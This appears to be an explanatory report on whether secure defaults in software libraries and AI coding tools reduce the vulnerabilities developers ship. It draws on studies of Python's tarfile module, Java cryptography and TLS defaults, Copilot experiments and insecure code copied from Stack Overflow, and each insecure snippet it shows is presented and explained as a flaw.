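# Do secure defaults in AI code generation reduce the vulnerabilities developers ship?

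## What a default is and how it could change what developers ship

In software, a default is what a tool does when the developer doesn't specify otherwise. Programmers rely on defaults in libraries (ready-made code that a program calls for one job, such as unpacking compressed files) and frameworks (larger bodies of code that handle most of the routine work of a website or app). Many of these defaults affect security. For example, one library checks a server's identity before sending it a password, while another skips the check unless the developer asks for it.

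AI tools that write code add another layer of defaults. A developer who asks one for a login page also gets decisions that the request never mentioned, such as how to store the passwords. The question is whether making those choices secure lowers the number of vulnerabilities in released software.

A tool is secure by default when it makes the safe choice if given no instruction and requires a deliberate step to make the unsafe one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies describe such products in joint guidance as secure "out of the box", with little or no configuration.

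### One line of Python, two defaults

The programming language Python comes with a module for unpacking tar archives, which bundle many files into one. This is the usual way to call it:

```python
import tarfile

with tarfile.open("upload.tar.gz") as tar:
    tar.extractall()
```

File names in an archive can include a path. An attacker can build an archive in which a name starts with a slash or contains `..`, which means "the folder above". Up to Python 3.13, the last line uses those names without checking them, so the attacker's file can land outside the destination folder and overwrite an important file. From Python 3.14, the same line applies a filter called `data`, which strips leading slashes and blocks files and links that would end up outside the destination. A developer who wants the old behaviour now has to write `tar.extractall(filter="fully_trusted")`.

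So the program's text is identical in both cases, and only the meaning of saying nothing has changed.

People had known of the problem since 2007. For years the main protection was a warning on the manual page for Python's *tarfile*: "Never extract archives from untrusted sources without prior inspection." In *PEP 706*, the proposal that changed the default, Viktorin (2023) explained that a warning was not enough because the right inspection is tricky and many people skip it or get it wrong. Viktorin also rejected adding a separate safe version beside the old one, because that would have left the unsafe default in place. Backups of Unix machines legitimately use features that the filter blocks, so Python issued warnings for two releases before it switched the default.

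In *Open-Source Intelligence to Understand the Scope of N-Day Vulnerabilities* (2022), the security company Trellix describes manually checking 175 public code repositories that import the module. In 61% of them, the code kept the old default and unpacked archives without cleaning the file names. Trellix also showed GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as the developer types, filling in the unsafe call. Trellix's explanation is that Copilot learned from other people's code. If so, the library's old default had become the AI tool's default too.

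### Assistants, agents and flaws

A coding assistant, such as Copilot's autocomplete, suggests code that a developer accepts, edits or rejects. A coding agent plans, writes files, installs packages and runs code with little step-by-step direction. Amplifying, which gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no products, describes the difference this way: "The tool it picks is the tool that ships." A developer at least glances at an assistant's suggestion, but an agent may make many such choices before anyone reviews them.

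Either kind of tool can also receive a security instruction, an explicit request that the result be secure. The term covers requests to human developers too. Code written under such an instruction is not evidence about the default, because someone has asked for security.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. The US standards agency, NIST, lists more than a dozen official definitions under *vulnerability*, and most include the possibility of exploitation. Weakness is a looser term, which one definition under NIST's *weakness* describes as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability "under certain circumstances". The standard catalogue of weakness types is the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE. MITRE's *New to CWE* introduces it with the example of CWE-798, a password or key written directly into a product's source code. The archive problem belongs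 to CWE-22, path traversal.

According to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a CWE identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE identifies one publicly known flaw in one product. For example, the flaw in Python's archive module is CVE-2007-4559.

An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs, and API misuse is calling those functions in a way that works but breaks the library's security requirements. Unpacking a stranger's upload with the old `extractall()` is a clear example. The files appear where they should, the tests pass, and there is no error message, but the developer has ignored the one condition that the manual sets.

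### From the tool's default to the released product

Suppose a developer is building a site where customers upload photo archives. The developer asks an assistant for the upload feature without mentioning hostile archives. The assistant offers the lines above, and the server runs Python 3.13.

The default for this choice is insecure because the assistant wrote the plain call and Python's maintainers had decided what the plain call does. Either could have made the outcome safe, the assistant by adding `filter="data"` or the maintainers by switching the library's default earlier. On Python 3.14, where the library's default is secure, an assistant might still write `filter="fully_trusted"` unprompted and give the developer an insecure default. The accounting below is based on the code the developer ends up with by doing nothing.

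The developer then decides whether to keep the default. Most likely they try the feature with a sample archive, see the photos and move on. The keep rate is the chance that a developer leaves an insecure default in place. If the same developer uses Python 3.14 and a customer's archive contains a link to an absolute path, Python rejects the link and stops with an error. The quickest way to remove the error is to add `fully_trusted`. The override rate is the chance that a developer replaces a secure default with an insecure choice.

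Then a colleague reads the code, or an automated scanner checks it. The catch rate is the chance that someone finds an insecure choice and fixes it before it reaches customers. The old call is hard to catch because, as Viktorin wrote, it "looks benign in a code review". The override at least contains the words "fully trusted", which a reviewer might question.

### Four things that studies count

Researchers can stop and count at several points along that path, and the counts differ in kind.

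An insecure snippet is a fragment of code that contains a weakness when judged on its own. Snippets are easy to collect because a researcher can give an AI model the same request hundreds of times. Developers may never have used any of them.

A scanner finding is a possible flaw that an automated tool reports, and an attacker may have no way to exploit it. Trellix built a scanner for the archive problem and ran it on 257 repositories, including the 175 from the hand check. It flagged 65% of them, close to the 61% found by hand. The agreement suggests the scanner works, but both checks looked for the same pattern, a call with no cleaning before it, and neither established whether a hostile archive could reach that call. Trellix then applied the 61% rate to 588,840 repositories and estimated that more than 350,000 were vulnerable.

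A vulnerability is confirmed when someone has shown that an attacker could use the flaw. A finding can fall far short of that. In the Python developers' thread *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, one participant recalled that Pygments, a program that colours source code for display, received an unsolicited fix for this call. The project closed it because the code was not in a security-sensitive place, and then received the same fix again. The call would add one flaw to a count of pattern matches but none to a count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

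Vulnerabilities in released software are confirmed flaws in versions that people run. The question is about their number, which nobody can observe directly. The usual substitute is the count of published CVEs, which depends heavily on how hard people look for flaws. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Many of the flaws they find may be years old, so a doubling of the count is weak evidence that new code got worse. Breakdowns by type of flaw are also limited by a backlog at NIST, which adds such details to CVE records in the US national database. The backlog has been large since early 2024, and NIST has stopped scheduling work on most of the older part (NIST, 2026).

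A drop in one of these counts can therefore leave the next unchanged. When a model stops producing a certain insecure snippet, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities will not change if developers were already rewriting that snippet, or if it appeared only in code that no attacker could reach. Scanner findings can fall because developers have learned to write the same flaw in a form the scanner has no rule for. Fixing a finding does not by itself fix a product. Trellix later announced that it had patched 61,895 projects, but it had only proposed a change to each, which the owner could accept or reject. Even after an owner accepted, users still had the flaw until they installed a new version.

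### The accounting

The following formula is this report's own and does not come from any study. It organizes the evidence by step, from default to release. Cases in later sections supply evidence for each term.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of security choices in the software |
| d | share of those choices with an insecure default |
| k | keep rate |
| o | override rate |
| r | catch rate |

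Of the N choices, Nd start from an insecure default, and developers leave Ndk of them insecure. The other N(1 − d) start out secure, and developers turn N(1 − d)o of them insecure. Review then removes a share r of both groups, which leaves

insecure choices shipped = N(1 − r)[dk + (1 − d)o]

Developers who replaced one insecure choice with another count as having kept the first, including everyone who added their own faulty check before `extractall()`.

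Making every default secure sets d to zero, and the count becomes N(1 − r)o. Subtracting this from the line above gives the number of insecure choices removed:

N(1 − r)d(k − o)

The effect of changing the default depends on the difference k − o. If developers ended up with the insecure option equally often under either default, k would equal o and changing the default would achieve nothing. The larger the difference, the more the default determines which option they end up with. A higher catch rate in review shrinks the absolute gain, because review would have removed some of the insecure choices anyway, but it does not alter the proportional reduction in shipped vulnerabilities.

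Suppose, with invented numbers, that N = 1,000, d = 0.4, k = 0.8, o = 0.1 and r = 0.5. Developers keep 320 of the 400 insecure defaults and replace 60 of the 600 secure defaults with insecure choices. Review catches half of these 380 insecure choices, and 190 ship. If every default were secure, developers would override 100 of the 1,000, and 50 insecure choices would ship after review.

If AI tools make code easier to produce, the amount of software might grow fourfold. With N = 4,000 and every default still secure, developers would ship 200 insecure choices, slightly more than the 190 at the start. Without secure defaults, they would ship 760. Someone who compared only the totals before and after would wrongly conclude that secure defaults had failed. Someone who looked only at the rate per choice, which fell from 19% to 5%, would miss that attackers had more insecure choices to exploit.

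The result is a count of insecure choices. Attackers cannot reach some of them, so the count is an upper bound on the vulnerabilities these choices cause in released software.

### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes that the rates stay fixed when the defaults change, and they probably do not. The choices that still have insecure defaults may be the ones where the secure option is a nuisance, so developers may override those more often once they are switched. If the override rate on the 400 switched choices in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the number shipped would fall from 190 to 110, not to 50. The catch rate could also fall. If reviewers faced with four times as much code caught only a fifth of the insecure choices instead of half, the 200 shipped would become 320. But the formula also understates the benefit of secure defaults in one respect, because its single catch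 rate does not reflect that an explicit override is easier to spot than a silent default.

With AI tools, d can change. A library's default stays the same until a maintainer edits it, whereas a model's default is a tendency. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and a model update was more likely to break that behaviour than behaviour the prompt specified. Surrounding code matters too, since every leading agent tested in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) copied flaws from the code it was working in.

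A secure default can also be faulty. OSV's *PSF 2025 7* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a way to bypass the filter that Python made its default, so that links could point outside the destination folder. The formula assigns zero risk when developers keep a secure default, but for a while that was wrong for everyone who relied on this filter.

The largest omission is the flaws that no default covers. Suppose the photo site lets any logged-in customer open any other customer's album by changing a number in the web address. The developer never wrote the rule about who may see which record, and no library could have supplied it by default, because the library's author could not have guessed it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of applications that people build by instructing agents, names permission checks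 on the server as a recurring requirement that users leave unstated. It recommends that the makers of agents turn such requirements into rules that software can check at every stage. These flaws are not counted in N, so all of them would remain even if d were zero.

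## Cryptographic and TLS libraries, with and without an assistant

An encryption library can make nearly every choice its job involves, such as the cipher, the key length and how to handle long messages, whereas no library can decide who may open which photo album. For more than a decade, researchers have counted what developers do when a library makes the encryption choices well or badly, and their counts give some first rough numbers for the keep rate and the override rate.

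### How a call for AES ends up in ECB mode

AES is the standard cipher for encrypting data with a secret key. It encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a longer message needs a rule, called a mode, for splitting it into blocks and combining the results.

The simplest mode, electronic codebook (ECB), encrypts each block separately with the same key. Identical blocks of the message therefore become identical encrypted blocks, so an attacker can see which parts repeat without being able to read them.

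Cipher block chaining, or CBC, mixes each block with the encrypted version of the one before. Write Mᵢ for block i of the message, E for encryption with the key, and ⊕ for combining two blocks bit by bit. Block i of the output is then

Cᵢ = E(Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

The first block has no predecessor, so the program starts the chain with a random block C₀, the initialization vector (IV). Encrypting the same message twice gives two unrelated results if the IV is fresh each time, but identical results if the IV is constant, so an attacker can again tell that the messages match.

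Cryptographers judge encryption modes by a game. An attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one, chosen by coin flip, and guesses which it was. A mode passes if no attacker does noticeably better than chance, even over many rounds. ECB fails because the attacker can submit one message made of two identical blocks and one made of two different blocks, then check whether the two output blocks match.

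In Java, a programmer chooses the cipher with a short piece of text:

```java
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
```

The text can also name a mode and a padding scheme (a way of filling up the last block), as in `"AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding"`, but only the cipher's name is required. If the programmer leaves out the rest, Java and Android use ECB, so a developer can correctly choose AES and still get the weakest mode. The documentation did not mention this default at the time of the first large count.

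### What Android developers did with the default

That count comes from Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*. They built a tool that traces which values reach the cryptographic calls in a finished app, and ran it on apps collected from Google Play in mid-2012. The tool finished analyzing 11,748 apps that used cryptography, and 10,327 of them (88%) broke at least one of six rules, including those against ECB, constant IVs and constant keys.

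Using ECB was the most common violation. In 5,656 apps the developer named only a cipher and got ECB by default, and in another 2,000 the developer chose ECB explicitly.

The paper also lists how often each cipher string occurred, for strings used by at least 100 apps, which allows a rough estimate of how often developers kept the insecure option. For AES, 4,803 calls left out the mode and got ECB by default. Another 7,503 named a mode, and 818 of those named ECB. So 5,621 of 12,306 calls, or 46%, used ECB, counting those that named it explicitly. If the library had defaulted to a safe mode and the other calls had stayed the same, ECB would have remained in 818 calls, or 7%.

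I wouldn't rely heavily on the 7%. Of the 1,577 calls to the older cipher DES that specified a mode, 1,372 specified ECB, so specifying a mode didn't in itself show that the developer had been careful. These totals may also count the same code many times if many apps share it.

Android's standard cryptographic library had a secure default for the initialization vector (IV), generating a random one if the developer supplied none. Egele and colleagues still found 1,932 apps that used a constant IV instead. They don't report how many apps used CBC, so we can't calculate how often developers overrode the default. Developers may have chosen a constant for convenience, because a random IV has to be stored or sent with the message so that it can be decrypted.

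The researchers tried to exploit these violations in two apps. They could decrypt the traffic that a game with between 50 and 100 million installations sent to its servers, and they could recover the user's Google password from a bookmark manager with at least a million installations. Both apps used ECB, but the attacks worked because each app also used a constant key, the same one in every copy of the app. A safer default mode would not have protected either app. Constant keys were the second most common violation, found in 3,644 apps. A library can generate a key, but it cannot keep the key secret if the developer writes it into the program.

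A small open-source password manager shows the same thing over time. Its first versions used ECB. The developer then moved to CBC but hard-coded a constant IV, and later switched to random IVs but generated them with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

For most of the 88%, nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the misuse. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) make this objection to several Android studies, which reported misuse in 87% to 96% of apps without examining whether the findings were valid or severe. All of these results are scanner findings in the terms used earlier.

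Egele and colleagues proposed changing the default or banning calls that do not name a mode. They acknowledged that backward compatibility makes the change hard. If a program encrypted its files with plain `"AES"` and the default mode then changed, the same call could no longer decrypt them.

### Five Python libraries and 256 developers

Counts of finished apps can't separate the library's effect from the developer's, because developers pick their own libraries. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting Python programmers through GitHub and assigning each of them one of five libraries. PyCrypto was the most popular, and M2Crypto exposed the options of the older OpenSSL. The other three, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, were advertised as easy to use safely.

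Participants wrote code in the browser. One group worked with symmetric encryption, where the same key encrypts and decrypts. They had to create a key, store it in a password-protected file, and encrypt and decrypt a text. The other group worked with asymmetric encryption, where a public key encrypts and a private key decrypts, and also had to validate a certificate. The instructions described an app for volunteers whose devices might be "confiscated and hacked", so everyone knew that security mattered.

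The table gives the mistakes in the symmetric encryption task.

| Library | Developers in the symmetric group | Weak cipher | Weak mode | Constant IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 41 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| M2Crypto | 20 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| cryptography.io | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyczar | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyNaCl | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows are zeros because those libraries don't require the developer to choose a cipher or mode. PyCrypto left those choices to the developer, and its defaults were ECB and an empty IV. Across the symmetric tasks, the odds that a working solution was also secure were about 19 times as high with cryptography.io as with PyCrypto, 25 times with Keyczar and 11 times with PyNaCl. For M2Crypto the difference was not statistically significant.

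The mistakes that remained sat next to the part that the library handled. Storing a key in a password-protected file means turning the password into a key, with a deliberately slow function and a random value called a salt. PyNaCl had no function for this, and 17 participants improvised an insecure one. With cryptography.io the function existed but the developer had to supply the salt, and 10 participants used a fixed one. (Storing users' passwords raises the same difficulty, and has its own literature.)

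The most telling comparison is between two layers of cryptography.io. The simple layer, "recipes", makes the choices for the developer, and the detailed layer, "hazmat", leaves them open. Participants could do most of the symmetric work with recipes, but the asymmetric tasks needed hazmat. Cryptography.io was the only library whose asymmetric solutions were less secure than its symmetric ones. The choices left open probably explain this result, since both layers had the same maintainers and stated priorities, although the tasks also differed.

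Working examples in the documentation were the best predictor of whether a developer's code ran, and solutions that included pasted code had about three times the odds of working. Good documentation made up for a complicated interface in getting code to work, but not in making it secure. PyCrypto's manual included an example that used ECB, and people copied it.

Keyczar shows why working code matters even if security is the only concern. Its working solutions were secure more often than those of the other four libraries, but there were only 23 of them, 16 symmetric and 7 asymmetric. Participants complained strongly about the documentation. A developer with a deadline would presumably have switched to PyCrypto and lost the protection of Keyczar's defaults.

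Of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part, 256 remained in the analysis. Dropout varied by library, so those who finished with Keyczar may have been unusually skilled or persistent. Participants were unpaid. In 78 of 396 cases, participants rated their solution secure when the researchers had judged it insecure, which suggests that self-review is not a reliable way to catch such mistakes.

Outside the laboratory, *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (Wickert and Breitfelder, 2021) found at least one cryptographic misuse in 52% of 895 popular Python projects. Studies of Java had reported rates of up to 99.59%, and Wickert and Breitfelder attribute part of the difference to the design of some Python libraries. The lower rate in Python is consistent with the experiment, but the size of the difference is less meaningful because each study used its own detector and rules.

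### Certificates and hostnames

Acar and colleagues' certificate task had the worst results of any task, with 22% of the solutions working and none secure. Certificates are part of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic and most other connections between programs (older versions were called SSL). TLS encrypts a connection, but encryption doesn't help if the program has connected to an attacker.

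The server first presents a certificate, a file that ties a domain name to the server's public key. It carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures the computer trusts. The program should then make two checks. Certificate validation tests whether a trusted authority signed the certificate and whether the certificate is still in date. Hostname verification tests whether the name in the certificate is that of the server the program meant to reach.

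The second check is needed because an attacker can present a genuine certificate for a different domain. Suppose an attacker controls the Wi-Fi in a café and owns the domain `evil.example`, for which any authority will issue a genuine certificate. When the victim's mail program tries to reach `mail.example.com`, the attacker intercepts the connection and presents that certificate. It passes validation, so the program can detect the attack only by comparing the name in the certificate with the one it requested.

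Java's basic tool for such connections does one of these checks by default:

```java
SSLSocketFactory f = (SSLSocketFactory) SSLSocketFactory.getDefault();
SSLSocket socket = (SSLSocket) f.createSocket("mail.example.com", 993);
```

This code validates the certificate against Java's list of trusted authorities. It does not compare names. For that, the developer has to add something like this:

```java
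SSLParameters p = socket.getSSLParameters();
p.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(p);
```

Against an honest server the program behaves identically with and without the extra lines, so ordinary testing will never show that they are missing.

### Forty-four professionals, with and without Copilot

The main experiment on AI assistants and security libraries includes this pair of defaults, one safe and one unsafe in the same call. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers with at least a year of Java experience through a freelancing site. Each wrote two pieces of code within two hours, one with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and one without any AI tool. Everyone could search the web. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing, so 22 people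 did each task with Copilot and 22 without.

One task required a method that opens a TLS connection to a server. The other used Google's version of OAuth, which lets an app read someone's data without learning their password. The app had to get the user's consent and then count their unread Gmail messages.

Copilot helped developers finish both tasks faster. All 44 TLS solutions worked, and those written with Copilot took 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

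Not one solution was fully secure in either group. The faults in the TLS task were these:

| Fault | What Java does by default | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any certificate | Validates certificates | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| No hostname verification | Does not compare names | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Old TLS version, or none specified | Depends on the Java version | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |

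The first two rows are among the cleanest measurements in this literature of how often developers keep or override a default. Only 3 of 44 developers (7%) overrode the safe default, and all 44 kept the unsafe one. Copilot made no visible difference to either figure. Mousavi and colleagues draw the same contrast and recommend that library designers build in the safe behaviour.

The 7% is probably too low for everyday development. The researchers had added their server's certificate to every machine's trusted list, so the safe default worked and nobody saw an untrusted-certificate error. In ordinary work, developers often test against a server whose certificate no authority has signed. Java then stops with an error, and the fastest way past it is to write code that accepts every certificate.

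The OAuth solutions shared a different set of omissions. None used the `state` parameter, a random value that the app sends with its request and checks in the reply so that an attacker can't substitute their own reply. None used PKCE, which stops someone who intercepts the authorization code from exchanging it for access. All stored the app's secret in readable form, but I'd give this less weight because a desktop app can't hide a secret from the person who runs it. Two developers, both working without Copilot, sent data over an unencrypted connection.

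Every OAuth solution had several of these faults, so Copilot's main effect was to double the number of developers who ended the session with a working program. Those programs were about as insecure as those written without it. In the accounting above, N went up and the rate per choice stayed the same. Since unfinished programs don't ship, finishing more of them means more insecure code can ship.

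The developers knew that the researchers would judge security as well as function, but only seven mentioned security in a prompt, and five of those had just pasted a sentence from the task description. Because Copilot mostly received no security instruction, its answers are fair evidence about its defaults.

Of the two who did ask, one told Copilot to act as a "tech architect and security expert" and got code with all three TLS faults, including the acceptance of any certificate. The code came with a note to replace that part before production. When the participant asked it to double-check the security, Copilot fixed the certificate check. The other participant asked for a security review of finished OAuth code and received sensible advice about storing credentials, but did not apply it.

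Mousavi and colleagues then returned to the 38 chat sessions they still had and ended each with a request to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". Copilot fixed 13 of 14 faults in the TLS version and the single case of accepting any certificate. It fixed 42% of the missing hostname checks, and in 45% of the remaining cases it recommended the check without writing it. On OAuth, it gave advice about secrets and tokens but did not mention `state` or PKCE.

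Asking for a review therefore helps, but unevenly, and someone has to think to ask. The participants had little reason to. On the TLS task, one developer with Copilot and three without said that their solution was insecure. On the OAuth task, two with Copilot and five without said this.

### Is an unspecified TLS version a mistake?

The third row of the table depends on a judgement worth re-examining. Mousavi and colleagues counted a fault if the developer chose an outdated version of TLS, and also if the developer specified no version, because they reasoned that this might allow insecure defaults. Their printed example of Copilot-assisted code specifies no version.

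When two programs set up a TLS connection, the client announces the highest version it supports and the server picks the version to use. According to Oracle, Java 8 has had TLS 1.2 enabled by default since its release. A Java 8 program that named no version would therefore use at least 1.2 with any modern server. The risk was that it would also accept the broken versions 1.0 and 1.1 if the other side offered nothing better.

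That risk ended by default in April 2021, when Oracle (2021) published release notes for Java 11.0.11 stating that TLS 1.0 and 1.1 "have now been disabled by default". Anyone who wants them back has to edit a configuration file at their own risk. A change request at OpenJDK, the open-source project behind Java, records the same step for updates of Java 7 and 8, following Java 16. It also explains that the switch was practical because 99% of the 150,000 most popular websites already supported TLS 1.2. Libraries can change the default for TLS more easily than for AES because both ends of a TLS connection are present and can agree on a newer version, whereas a file encrypted in ECB mode five years ago still has to be decrypted in ECB mode.

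GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the experiment took place at least three years after the change. A developer who doesn't specify a TLS version gets a safe one on an up-to-date Oracle Java, so it is wrong to call the omission misuse.

Many companies run old Java installations that predate the disabling of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by default, and not every edition kept that change. codingtim's *Java 8/11 disabled TLS 1.0/1.1 by default*, a personal blog post and so a weak source, reports that Amazon's edition switched the old versions back on. Setting a minimum TLS version explicitly therefore helps when a developer doesn't know where the program will run.

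Naming a version, though, keeps a program from benefiting when its platform's defaults improve. Oracle explains that a connection set up for `"TLSv1.1"` supports nothing newer. Similarly, one set up for `"TLSv1.2"` misses TLS 1.3, which newer Java releases use by default. The same applies to key lengths. When Oracle raised the default for RSA keys from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, programs that specified no length got the longer keys with the update, while those with 1,024 written into the code kept the shorter ones.

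The published counts don't separate the developers who asked for an old version from those who named none, so nobody can correct the 19 and the 18 from the paper alone. The finding that no solution was fully secure still holds, because all 44 lacked the hostname check. The follow-up is less encouraging than it first appeared, because Copilot's best result, 13 of 14, was on the fault that the platform may already have neutralised, and its 42% was on the one that leaves users exposed to an attacker on a café network.

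### What newer models do

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and earlier results are worse. In 2024, Mousavi and others gave ChatGPT 48 Java tasks that used five security libraries, with no developer involved. About 70% of the programs contained a misuse, and for some tasks, including OAuth, every program did.

In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) ran the cryptography and TLS tasks from that study on the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 and on Llama 3.3, an older open model. The tasks covered 12 functions, such as encrypting a text or opening a TLS connection. Each was worded three ways, and the researchers generated 30 programs per wording. When the prompt didn't mention security, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs contained a misuse, compared with 58.5% of Llama's.

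The 70% and 37% figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier one includes OAuth and other libraries that Lu and colleagues left out. Still, 37% is high for code that contains little besides the security call. The researchers also turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning and allowed one attempt with no testing, so a coding agent built on the same model might do better.

Misuse varied widely by task. GPT-5.5 made no detected mistake in public-key encryption, digital signatures or random numbers. It had trouble turning passwords into keys, storing keys and opening TLS connections, roughly the same tasks that Acar and colleagues' participants had failed at nine years earlier. Every valid program Llama wrote for symmetric encryption, hostname verification or certificate validation contained a misuse. Lu and colleagues think this is because these tasks involve several security decisions that a plain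 description of the job leaves out.

They then added a general instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms, which lowered GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 points to about 18%, and Llama's by only 5.2 points. Automatically selected code examples in the prompt worked better for both models, reducing misuse to 10.5% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for Llama. With extracts from Java's official API documentation instead, it was 23.1% and 45.7%. Models, like the Python developers, seem to benefit more from working examples than from descriptions, but the statistical uncertainty is large because there are only 12 distinct functions.

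Given a list of known mistakes to avoid, GPT-5.5 produced 1,016 valid programs with no detected misuses. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the list came from the same catalogue that the researchers used for grading, so the model had in effect been told what they would check for.

All of these methods add something to the prompt. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) instead tries to shift the model's default. The researchers assembled 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. The programs in each pair did the same job but differed in one cryptographic decision, which was safe in one and unsafe in the other. They recorded how the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) differed between the two versions, and extracted one direction that the repairs had in common. Adding that direction while the model wrote code raised the share of secure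 results by 5 to 15 percentage points in five models, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. This is a real gain for a default, though smaller than the gain GPT-5.5 got from a plain instruction on different tasks.

Even if a model chose perfect defaults for every library call, someone would still have to write the surrounding code. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, went through nine large Java systems by hand, about 2.1 million lines, and marked every line that implemented a security feature. Projects usually took cryptographic primitives from libraries but needed substantial code of their own to connect them, and that code is where the constant keys and fixed salts turn up.

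Automated tools do not catch much of this yet. Mousavi and colleagues tried CryptoGuard, a scanner for cryptographic mistakes in Java, but abandoned it because it did not reliably detect the TLS faults. They found no automated tool for OAuth, so two people had to read every solution. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports that models writing Rust repeat familiar human mistakes and also call functions that don't exist. The compiler rejects those calls but not the familiar errors, and well-configured general-purpose scanners missed the subtler mistakes.

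## Insecure code copied from Stack Overflow

The developers in the Copilot experiment never saw an untrusted-certificate error, but these errors often come up in ordinary work. Developers who see one usually search for the error message. For years that search has tended to lead to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code that readers can paste into their own programs.

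### How one snippet spreads

Suppose a post on the site answers the untrusted-certificate error with this code:

```java
new X509TrustManager() {
    public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
    public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
    public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() { return null; }
}
```

Java calls these methods to check a certificate, and a method rejects the certificate by throwing an exception. An empty method never throws an exception, so the program accepts any certificate, including one from an attacker on a café's Wi-Fi. The connection works, and the developer moves on. Other developers with the same connection error find the post, vote for it because it worked, and paste the code too.

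Correcting a snippet on Stack Overflow doesn't correct the programs that already contain it. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) describes a snippet posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses. By July 2020 an edit had fixed two of them, but a program containing the 2013 version keeps all three unless its developer goes back to the page and updates the code.

Copying an empty certificate check overrides a secure default, because Java validates certificates unless the code disables validation. Copying can also pass on an insecure default. For example, anyone who copies plain `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` from a post gets ECB mode. Copied code can therefore raise both the rate at which developers override secure defaults and the rate at which they keep insecure ones.

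### Tracing snippets into 1.3 million apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) measured how widely developers had copied insecure code from Stack Overflow. They collected every Android post on the site up to March 2016 and found 3,834 distinct snippets that called a security library.

Two reviewers judged the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled a snippet insecure only if it was plainly so, for example because it used a fixed key or switched off certificate checks. Code that fell short of best practice but was not plainly insecure counted as secure. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these labels from the words in the code and ran it on the whole set. It marked 1,161 snippets (30%) as insecure. In its best test round, it correctly flagged 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly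 flagged 7 of 188 secure ones.

Next they searched for the snippets in 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play. Apps come as compiled code, so they converted both apps and snippets into graphs that show which instructions use the results of which others. They counted a match only if the graphs were at least 91% similar and the constants, calls to security libraries and class structure were the same.

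| Apps containing | Number | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Any matched security-related snippet | 200,672 | 15.4% |
| At least one insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
| The empty certificate check | 180,388 | 13.8% |
| Any other insecure snippet | 43,941 | 3.4% |
| A secure snippet that did a security job | 73,839 | 5.7% |

Later papers often misreport these figures. The abstract gives 97.9% as the share of apps with an insecure snippet, but that is a share of the 200,672 apps with a match. Fischer's follow-up paper reports that copied certificate code made 91% of tested apps vulnerable, but the count behind that figure, 183,268, is 14% of the tested apps.

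The count for the empty certificate check is less reliable than the others. Empty methods contain no code to compare, so the researchers matched this snippet by method names alone. Programming editors can generate empty methods with the same names when a developer starts to write a certificate check, so some of the 180,388 developers may never have seen the post. Apps also bundle other people's libraries, and one advertising library with an empty check could account for thousands of apps.

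Of the 183,268 apps with insecure certificate or connection code, 182,659 matched code from a question, and only 22,040 matched code from an answer. People who ask for help usually post code they already have, which also suggests that the empty check was already in use before it was posted on Stack Overflow. Fischer and colleagues concede that their method cannot fully prove where a snippet came from. They think Stack Overflow is the likely source because developers rely on it heavily and because the most-viewed snippets appeared in the most apps.

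An empty check exposes an app's users wherever the developer got the code, provided the app uses the check for a connection that matters. The researchers examined the snippets but did not attack the apps, so the totals are only scanner findings. The 3.4% is the firmer figure for copying, because those matches required the same structure and constants. It includes about 18,000 apps with the ECB snippet.

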